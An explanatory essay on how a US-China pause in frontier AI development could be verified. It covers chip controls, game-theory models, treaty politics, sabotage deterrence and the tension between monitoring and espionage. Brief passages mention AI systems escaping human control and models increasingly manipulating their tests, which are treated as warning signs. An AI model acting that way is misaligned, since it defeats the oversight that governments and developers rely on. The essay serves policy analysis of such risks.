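The most extreme design builds one model into the circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas, which permanently holds a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tests had appeared when the article came out. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips if each held as much as the HC1. The HC1 has rewritable memory for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior, so even this design does not completely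 fix the model.

Companies have had little reason to buy chips built for one model, because a better model soon replaces it. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article from October 2026, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make such chips more attractive. But if someone found a dangerous flaw in the model after the chips were made, the owner might have to replace them.

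The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use. The paper concludes that governments could halt production if they had to, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

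Existing chips are harder to control. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds it considerably easier to track new production than chips that companies have already sold. Fithian replies that AI chips are expensive and leave long paper trails, partly because American businesses deduct them from their taxes. Those records should help inspectors find most chips in the United States, but smugglers do not keep accurate tax records. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census.

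Until owners retired their old chips, inspectors would have to check that nobody was training frontier models on them. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this are still under development. He thinks a violation would still be hard to hide because of its size. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and a company could hardly do that while pretending to use all its chips for something else.

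### How long a pause could last

Eichengreen and colleagues say a pause could last "a decade or more," depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer today needs 29,000 chips for 100 days to train a model. The table shows how many chips of the same type a developer would need five and ten years from now to train an equally good model in 100 days, at two illustrative rates of improvement in efficiency.

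| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| 3 times | about 120 | 1 |

A cheat who wanted to overtake today's best models would need more chips than this. Still, well before the ten years were over, the faster rate would leave inspectors looking for a project too small to find. The hardwired pause would therefore probably need something like MIRI's research limits, even though they are the hardest part of its agreement to verify.

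*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to examine a related problem. If compute keeps growing during a pause that both sides obey, a government that secretly resumes training can reach the frozen frontier sooner. The other side then has less time to react and needs more monitoring, which may eventually cost more than the two countries will pay. The hardwired pause partly avoids this because the stock of chips that can train frontier models would shrink. However, more efficient training would have much the same effect as more chips.

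Eichengreen and colleagues answer that the two governments would be in a repeated game, in which a government that cheats for a short-term gain risks losing all the later benefits of cooperation. That risk should deter a government that expects to get caught and to need the agreement for years, but it would not deter one that expects a secret lead to be decisive, since its rival would then have no later chance to punish it.

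### Who gains from a halt in production

The burden on each country would depend on the order of the steps. If chip production stopped tomorrow, the United States would keep far more AI hardware than China. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone. China has stayed out of agreements limiting nuclear weapons while its forces are smaller, and it would probably see a halt in chip production as another attempt to keep it behind.

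Retiring old chips would have the opposite effect, because the United States has many more to retire. If both countries gave up all their training chips, the American lead in training hardware would disappear, so Beijing would want retirement to start sooner than Washington would. One proposal is to keep some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. The two governments would also have to agree on who could use them.

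The new chips could revive the H20 dispute over hidden controls. A chip that runs only approved models would be openly controlled, and whoever approved the models would decide which ones Chinese companies could run. Beijing might accept such chips if it had an equal say in approvals and could make the chips in its own factories.

Those factories would have to be part of any agreement. Fithian says China has come closest to building a complete chip supply chain of its own, though it still imports some components and can make only the second-best type of lithography machine. Scher suggests monitoring factories, including those of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and having independent engineers take finished chips apart to check the chips' capabilities. China has accepted hundreds of inspections of civilian chemical plants, so inspecting chip factories would have some precedent. But China built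 up this industry largely because American controls cut off its supplies, and inspectors could learn which foreign parts it still needs.

China has some leverage too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking equipment. The paper includes refined rare earths among the materials that governments could control.

The plan Holliday and Fithian studied assumes that both governments want a pause, but that each will stop only if it can verify that the other has stopped. They do not claim that chip controls could force China into a pause. Fithian thinks that if China openly refused, other countries could slow its AI development a lot, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday adds that a temporary American pause might interest China in joining.

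There is little sign of that interest yet. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026) reports that Chinese AI researchers are resisting American calls for a slowdown and prefer targeted safeguards. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of the plan but could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure. Even then, the two governments would have to find and register most of the existing chips before either could rely on a pause, and they have not begun a joint count.

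## The case that no verified agreement will be reached

Inspectors and monitoring equipment are useful only if both governments want an agreement, and many specialists doubt that they do. Some specialists oppose an agreement altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why governments are spending so much on it. Others would welcome an agreement but don't expect one.

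### What the leader would give up

Daley warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A simple game shows why. Suppose the first country to build very capable AI gains a lasting advantage worth 100 points, and the other country gets nothing. If both countries race, the one that is ahead has an 80 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it is certain to win. If both hold back, they share the benefits equally. Each cell gives the leader's expected points first, then the follower's.

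| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
| Leader races | 100, 0 | 80, 20 |

In this game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the leader also prefers an open race to mutual restraint, because it expects 80 points from the race and only 50 from restraint. Perfect verification would rule out the outcomes in which one country races alone, but the leader would still refuse the deal. An unequal split would not help, because the leader would want at least 80 of the 100 points and the follower at least 20, so neither could gain anything over racing.

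Trump seems to see the contest this way. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins," according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

The example rule restricts the leader less, since the leader could still train as large a model as it likes. But it could no longer surprise the follower, who would learn from its declarations when to speed up. Daley thinks both sides might still want this kind of warning, but only if they expect development to continue, don't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and care more about avoiding an emergency effort to catch up than about secrecy.

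The result changes if the follower can catch up within months. Racing then brings only a brief advantage, while both countries spend more and take less care. Suppose mutual restraint is still worth 50 points to each, an open race gives the leader 45 and the follower 35, and a country that races alone gets 60 while the other gets 30. Both are still tempted to cheat, but they now prefer mutual restraint to an open race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reliable verification could make a deal possible.

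Fear of losing control can have the same effect even when a lead would last. Return to the first game and suppose that any race, by one country or both, might end with AI systems escaping human control, which would cost each country 100 points. If the chance of that is q, the leader's expected payoffs are:

open race = 80 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

racing alone = 100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

| Chance of losing control | Open race | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | What the leader wants |
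|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 50 | No deal |
| 20 percent | 44 | 60 | 50 | A deal, but it would cheat if it could |
| 30 percent | 26 | 40 | 50 | A deal, with no wish to cheat |

The leader prefers a deal only if it puts the chance of disaster above about 17 percent. Above 25 percent, it would not race even in secret as long as it believed the follower was holding back, so verification would only have to reassure it of that. But if the leader puts the chance at 5 percent, it expects 71 points from an open race and refuses the deal.

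These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That is true in only some of these games. Leads in AI have lasted only months so far, which supports their argument. But the skeptics worry that AI could speed up its own development and make a lead of months permanent, and past leads are poor evidence about whether that will happen.

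### Senators, time and Chinese motives

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. In October 2026 they published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, which draws on interviews with leading negotiators. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who interviewed the brothers about it, summarized them as saying that no treaty will come if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris told him that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

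Negotiators are likely to know what stops a treaty, but the Harris brothers, who already distrusted Beijing, chose whom to interview. In an earlier interview, The Trajectory's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, they explained why they thought it dangerous to trust China on advanced AI. They do not oppose every deal, though. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* takes Jeremie Harris's position as a sign that China hawks who learn enough about the risks will come to favor treaties.

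A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. In September 2026, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing and testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause. Senators who didn't sign the letter might still vote for a finished treaty. But neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty would need many Republican votes.

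Opponents of an AI agreement could also keep raising the standard of proof. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how easily a country could dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. The opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. A senator could similarly reject an AI agreement because a training run might be split among dozens of small sites.

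Senate approval may not be enough either. The United States and Russia signed the START II missile treaty in 1993 and the Senate approved it in 1996, but it never came into force, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*. The Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, with conditions that the United States never met.

Treaties are also slow to negotiate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the first START treaty followed nine years of talks. In that time, more efficient training could make any threshold set at the start useless. The negotiators would have to write a rule that officials could update without another treaty, and senators might not want to give officials that power.

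The Americans who met Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 came away discouraged about China's motives. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage." Attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap."

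These are mostly American accounts of a single meeting, and the Carnegie Endowment offers a less damning explanation, which is that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Center himself thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that China's leaders talk about them a little more openly, and that having several capable models has made the country more confident. But he also thinks Beijing may see an American slowdown as a chance to sell its own models around the world.

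Biden officials told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that China had little interest in arms control for AI because it had no "muscle memory" of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But when he visited four Chinese cities, he told The Wire China, people at research institutes and technology companies brought up AI safety unprompted. That is decent evidence about Chinese researchers, but much weaker evidence about the officials who would have to admit inspectors. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Beijing might agree to rules about dangerous behavior by AI systems but refuse a cap that kept it in second place.

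### Doing without an agreement

The two governments can learn about each other's AI development without a treaty. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing while avoiding binding commitments and verifiable metrics. It cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was useful in a crisis although it imposed no limits. Under the recommended policy, each government would use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

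Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects, but they sometimes miss real ones and sometimes report ones that don't exist. Before 1991 they missed much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq had restarted the program, but inspectors the next year found no sign that it had. A government also can't use spying to prove its own innocence. If Beijing wrongly suspected a secret American training run, Washington could correct the mistake only by showing Beijing evidence.

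Keeping a lead over China is another substitute for an agreement, but it depends on knowing the size of the lead. If American companies needed four months to fix a dangerous flaw, a six-month lead would be enough but a three-month lead would not, so the government has to know the gap to within a couple of months. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, but those tests won't reveal a stronger model that a company or the army has kept to itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors extending the American lead because it gives more time to manage risks and gives Washington more leverage in negotiations. The list also recommends faster work on verification, so the lead is partly a way to get a better agreement.

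The most aggressive substitute for a verified agreement is the threat of sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals disable the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. The three named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

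A credible threat of sabotage could give the leader in the first game a reason to negotiate. If the follower had more than a 37.5 percent chance of wrecking the leader's project, and a wrecked project was worth nothing, the leader's expected payoff from an open race would fall from 80 points to below the 50 it could get from a deal. This is perhaps the best answer to the claim that a leader has no reason to negotiate.

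But sabotage requires better information than the example rule does. The attacker has to know which cluster is doing the dangerous work, how close it is to success, and whether a copy of the model exists elsewhere. A bid for dominance in AI may look like an ordinary commercial training run, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Suppose a government watches 40 large foreign clusters, one of which holds such a project. If its analysts would recognize the project 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect 5 percent of the innocent clusters, about two thirds of their alarms would be false. Under a policy of sabotage, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a cloud company, whereas under an inspection agreement it would lead to an unnecessary visit.

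States that relied on this threat would therefore have a strong reason to show rivals which of their projects were ordinary. They might want many of the same power meters and chip counts as states with an agreement, but they would have no agreed rules for using them. Each would also have to weigh openness against security, because information that reassures a rival also helps it choose targets.

### Warning signs and brakes

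Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks distrust does not rule out a deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would list warning signs in advance rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards could keep up, they would slow or stop specified kinds of development.

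Her possible warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. An inspector could check for jumps in compute use much as under the example rule. Checking for the other two would require evidence from inside the laboratory, so the proposal needs more monitoring than it may seem to. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both sides comply.

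In the temporary-lead game, heavier penalties can make up for a lower chance of detection. A leader that cheats gets 60 points if nobody notices, and 45 if the follower catches it and the open race resumes. Complying is worth 50, so the leader does better by cheating unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. If sanctions take another 15 points from a leader that is caught, that threshold falls to one third. Daley suggests consequences such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. In the lasting-lead game, detection deters cheating only if the penalties are very heavy, because a leader that gets caught still expects 80 points from the race.

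Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The United States and China both belong to it. The body has no treaty behind it, but members assess one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. This is evidence that rivals can hold each other to a technical standard without trust. But it is weak evidence about what they would accept for AI, because following rules against money laundering doesn't require either country to give up a possible path to world dominance. Nobody has tried Wagman's brakes, and nobody knows whether a government would stop when a warning sign appeared.

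### Agreements that skip the Senate

The objection about ratification is the easiest to answer, because the United States has often made verified agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on missile launchers by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. The letters that let American officials visit Chinese buyers and the 2022 agreement on audit papers did not go to the Senate as treaties either.

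The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer match for a limit on AI. It capped uranium enrichment and gave international inspectors extensive access, and President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump withdrew in 2018, although the inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A president can evidently get verification without the Senate but cannot bind the next president to it. Access to private American data centers would still require a new law.

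Specialists increasingly expect something looser than a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers, but finds that concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual formats. The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years and does not expect it to produce a single arms-control treaty.

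Past agreements between enemies are also evidence that hostility does not make a deal impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles while they were arming opposite sides in several wars. But the Soviet Union also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program. The United States and China have one agreement on AI, the November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal." It did not require either side to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

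### After a serious accident

Several of the skeptics think a disaster could change the prospects for an agreement. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that he expects an AI incident that kills people, such as a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He expects that Trump would then meet Xi and demand that China stop. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who expected little from the September summit, told The Economist in the article that Hindustan Times republished that concrete steps by both countries "might also need some accident or crisis."

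Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* credits the Cuban Missile Crisis and the large nuclear tests of the 1950s with pushing governments toward the 1963 test ban. The Los Angeles Times reports that a smaller shock, alarm over the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, led the Trump administration in spring 2026 to explore talks with Beijing that it had earlier shown little interest in. The newspaper's *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that those talks had produced few tangible results by November.

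There is much more evidence that a shock can bring leaders to negotiate than that it would make them accept inspectors. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open models, but Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests to her that it would be secretive about what had happened. An accident might also look like an attack, or each country might blame the other's companies for it.

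Even leaders who wanted a verified halt would have to rely on the verification methods available at the time. Jeremie Harris says the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The test-ban treaty came about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, and negotiators had already spent years arguing about seismographs and inspections.

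## Whether monitoring can avoid becoming espionage

Even leaders frightened enough to want a deal would have to decide how much of their own AI industry to show a rival. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. Daley doubts that anyone can fully separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. They disagree about collateral information, which is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the host kept the rule.

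### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both better off. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse to do this because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival in a war or an arms race.

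An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, the minimum comes from this formula:

value of the deal × chance of exposure ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose a secret project has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month, success is worth 100 points more than getting caught, and a month's work subtracts 2 points. Cheating is then worth 8 points a month on average. If the deal creates 20 points that can reward compliance, the chance of exposure must be at least 40 percent to deter cheating. The 10 percent of cases in which the project succeeds also expose it, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of the remaining cases. If the deal created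 only 10 points, monitoring would have to catch 78 percent of them.

A country may resist such extensive monitoring if it feels too dangerous, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had some reason to think so, since American officials admitted in January 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on United Nations inspection teams. The inspections never convinced the world that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

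A host may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed gaps in its forces, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could monitor through ordinary spying. China's smaller stock of advanced chips gives it a reason like Britain's to resist a full count.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, which is good evidence that the problem is common. But it isn't the only obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two governments must be open to a deal before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book gives a larger role to domestic uncertainty, such as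 a change of leader.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal if monitoring reveals nothing useful to an enemy. That result depends on the assumption that arms use up resources and bring no economic benefit. But AI development brings profits and economic growth, so a country that limits it gives up more than it would by limiting missiles.

### Silos, fermenters and data centers

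*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspections are riskier for some technologies than for others. It compares 24 military technologies on two variables. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

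Long-range rockets became easier to limit when their military and civilian versions became more distinct. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The United States therefore wanted extensive inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Rockets also had few uses, so examining one revealed little about the rest of the armed forces.

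Biotechnology has neither advantage. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in a "dead zone," along with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. The only agreement they found covering any of these technologies was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

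Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, as satellites took on more military and commercial work. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle would never attack satellites, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. A large American data center could cause the same argument, because its owner may sincerely call it commercial but have no easy way to prove it.

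AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone. The same chips and software can serve a bank or an army, an operator can switch from one use to the other within hours, and both governments want AI throughout their economies and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their comparison, but they thought most of the technologies they excluded would have scored badly on both variables.

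A cluster used only for frontier training seems closer to nuclear technology. Nuclear technology is also hard to identify as civilian or military from outside, but states have accepted inspections of it for decades. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this acceptance to the technology's isolation, since an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. A training cluster is similarly large, expensive and rare. A government could keep military and intelligence work out of it, so inspectors would see few state secrets. The example rule also counts operations regardless of purpose, so an inspector at a declared site would not have to decide whether a run was military.

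Separating government work does not protect the company's secrets, the most valuable of which are in the training cluster. If both governments exempt their military sites, someone still has to decide which sites are military.

### What the inspector could learn

The table lists the main kinds of data an inspector might collect under the example rule. Its entries on collateral information combine Daley's examples with inferences from how data centers work.

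| Data | Use under the example rule | Collateral information | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Show how fast a site could reach 10^26 FLOP | National computing capacity, shortages, perhaps smuggled chips | Government |
| Uptime | Show how long the chips worked | Breakdowns, maintenance skill, the timing of experiments | Both |
| Power use | Show whether the work looks like training | Surges of urgent work, efficiency, how a site depends on the grid | Government |
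| Network traffic | Show which chips worked together | How the company divides a model among chips, and customer data if anyone can read the content | Company |
| Workload samples | Show that the declared work took place | Code, training data and model weights, unless a sealed system examines them | Company |

Governments mainly worry about how a rival could use information that covers the whole country. A list of sites with their capacity and power connections, for example, would help an enemy choose targets for sabotage. Companies worry more about training methods, customer data and release dates, which they want to keep from domestic competitors as well as foreign ones. A government might be willing to reveal a company's release date to get a good agreement, but the company would gain nothing from that.

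Model weights matter to both monitoring and espionage. An inspector who copies a model's weights can take home a working model, but seeing a missile doesn't give an inspector a working missile.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal more than the host intended. Suppose a company declares that a training run starts on March 1, and a device reports each day whether the run has passed 10^26 FLOP. If the answer changes on day 29, the inspector can work out that the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, which implies roughly 100,000 chips at the rate used for the example rule. If the device reported only once, after 30 days, the inspector would learn that the cluster had at least about 96,000 chips, but not how many more. But less frequent reports could delay a warning by weeks.

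An inspector who could choose the threshold for each question would learn much more. Ten yes-or-no questions could narrow the size of a training run from anywhere below 10^27 FLOP to a range about 10^24 FLOP wide. The agreement would therefore have to specify the questions as well as the form of the answers.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that fear of spying and fear of cheating can make each other worse. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more proof. Getting that proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

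Better AI would speed up espionage that uses monitoring data. A rival could use the same software that finds forbidden training runs to combine this data with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and work out a laboratory's plans. The host also has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later, using tools that don't exist yet.

Power monitoring partly supports Daley's argument. A power meter alone leaves too much room for hidden computation. Kimpson and colleagues narrow this gap partly by letting the inspector's system read the numbers the chip is processing, because the energy an operation needs depends on them. Those numbers include the company's data and weights, so the better check requires access to more sensitive information.

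But it matters who sees those numbers. If a sealed facility reruns more samples of a company's work and reports only whether the results match, detection improves but the inspector learns almost nothing more. Daley's loop therefore seems strongest when data go directly to a rival government.

Daley's remedy is filterability. A system is filterable if the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else the equipment picks up, and if the host can verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. This would require limits on how long anyone may store data, and tests of what leaks when an inspector asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources. Daley cites research on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he cautions that it does not establish filterability for a whole monitoring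 system facing a hostile government.

A zero-knowledge proof is the strictest kind of filter, but the inspector still learns whatever the claim itself reveals, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. For example, the claim that a run crossed the threshold on day 29 would reveal the size of the cluster, however well the proof worked. The paper also cites earlier findings that quick checks have limits when a calculation relies on outside resources, even when privacy is not required. These limits probably matter more for rules that require human judgment of a model's behavior than for a rule that counts operations.

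Some researchers also doubt that a very narrow answer would expose cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post that sets out a monitoring system for rival states, calls for evidence of each piece of work because figures such as total training compute would probably not be enough to guard against covert development. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes the same approach, which engineers could add quickly to existing data centers. MIRI acknowledges that the evidence would contain business secrets and customer data, so the inspector could not receive it directly. Protecting the host's secrets would then depend on the equipment that processes the evidence.

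### A device that both sides can trust

Suppose a sealed box in an American data center reads the records of a training run and shows a green light if the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese inspector has to know that the Americans haven't rigged the light to stay green, and the Americans have to know that the box isn't storing or transmitting anything besides that result. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a box supplied by the other.

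Nuclear inspectors dealt with an easy version of this problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts this example and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. That is a fair objection to limits on dangerous capabilities, but less so to limits on compute, which leaves physical traces such as power use.

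Checking that an object is a real warhead is harder, because a detailed radiation measurement can reveal the warhead's design. Scientists therefore developed information barriers, which let an instrument take the full measurement inside a shielded enclosure, compare it with agreed criteria, and display only a red or green light. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors using a real plutonium weapon component. Britain and Norway later developed an information barrier together, so that both understood its design from the start.

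Another method compares each warhead with a trusted example, or "golden copy." The inspector needs to learn only whether the two match, but must have good reason to believe that the golden copy is genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that the radiation data are so detailed that it is hard to prove they contain nothing sensitive. It proposes removing the digital equipment that handled the measurement in similar designs, which leaves no digital hardware to authenticate. The paper also cites a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that used deep learning in a zero-knowledge check of warheads. Chinese nuclear scientists are evidently working on the same problem, which gives the two countries some shared expertise.

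Choosing devices at random helps with the remaining suspicion. The host provides several supposedly identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks some to take away and dismantle. The rest stay with the host and do the measurements. No device that has handled secrets leaves the country, and the host can't know which ones the inspector will take apart. If the host has tampered with two of 20 devices and the inspector dismantles ten, the inspector has about a 76 percent chance of picking at least one that was tampered with.

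Random selection works much less well for AI chips. It can expose a few altered chips among unaltered ones, but if the designer put the same flaw in every chip, an examiner who dismantles half of them still has to recognize it. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a small change would be easy to miss. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop a way to scan a finished chip and check it against its published design.

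It carries over better to simple equipment outside the chips. A current probe or an optical splitter has few parts, and both countries could make it from the same published drawings. Each could take some of these devices from the other's production line and test them.

A computer still has to analyze the records. MIRI proposes repeating the analysis on several trusted systems of different kinds, which could include one that each side trusts. If an American machine and a Chinese machine both had to report a match, neither supplier could secretly make a violation pass. The machines might disagree about an honest record, which would cause a dispute but wouldn't hide a violation.

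Using two machines makes a false answer less likely, but the host's secrets are harder to protect this way because both machines hold them and a leak from either would expose them. MIRI's design therefore also relies on disconnecting the machines from outside networks, watching them physically and wiping their memory. The host could keep the machines in its own country and let nothing out except the agreed result. That seems more achievable than proving that a complex chip has no hidden functions.

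### Who should do the inspecting

Someone has to operate this equipment and interpret its results. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on nuclear disarmament, treats the independence of inspectors as one of six measures of how strong an agreement's verification is. For a deal between the United States and China, there are three main possibilities for who could do this work.

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main risk |
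|---|---|---|
| Each government's own staff | Each government believes its own experts | Collateral information goes straight to the rival |
| A joint US-China body | Both control the equipment and data | Either side can block a finding |
| An international body | Neither rival handles raw data alone | Its staff may be spies, and each government may distrust its findings |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each verify compliance independently. This arrangement is the easiest to use for spying, but it is also the most convincing to the inspecting country, which doesn't have to rely on the other government or a neutral official to determine whether there was a violation.

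An international body keeps rival officials further from the raw data, but it doesn't remove the risk of espionage. The American spies in Iraq worked under United Nations cover. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to steal nuclear technology, according to Vaynman and Volpe. West Germany accepted the inspections anyway, partly to show Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb. An AI company would find inspections harder to accept, since leaked training methods could help a competitor within weeks.

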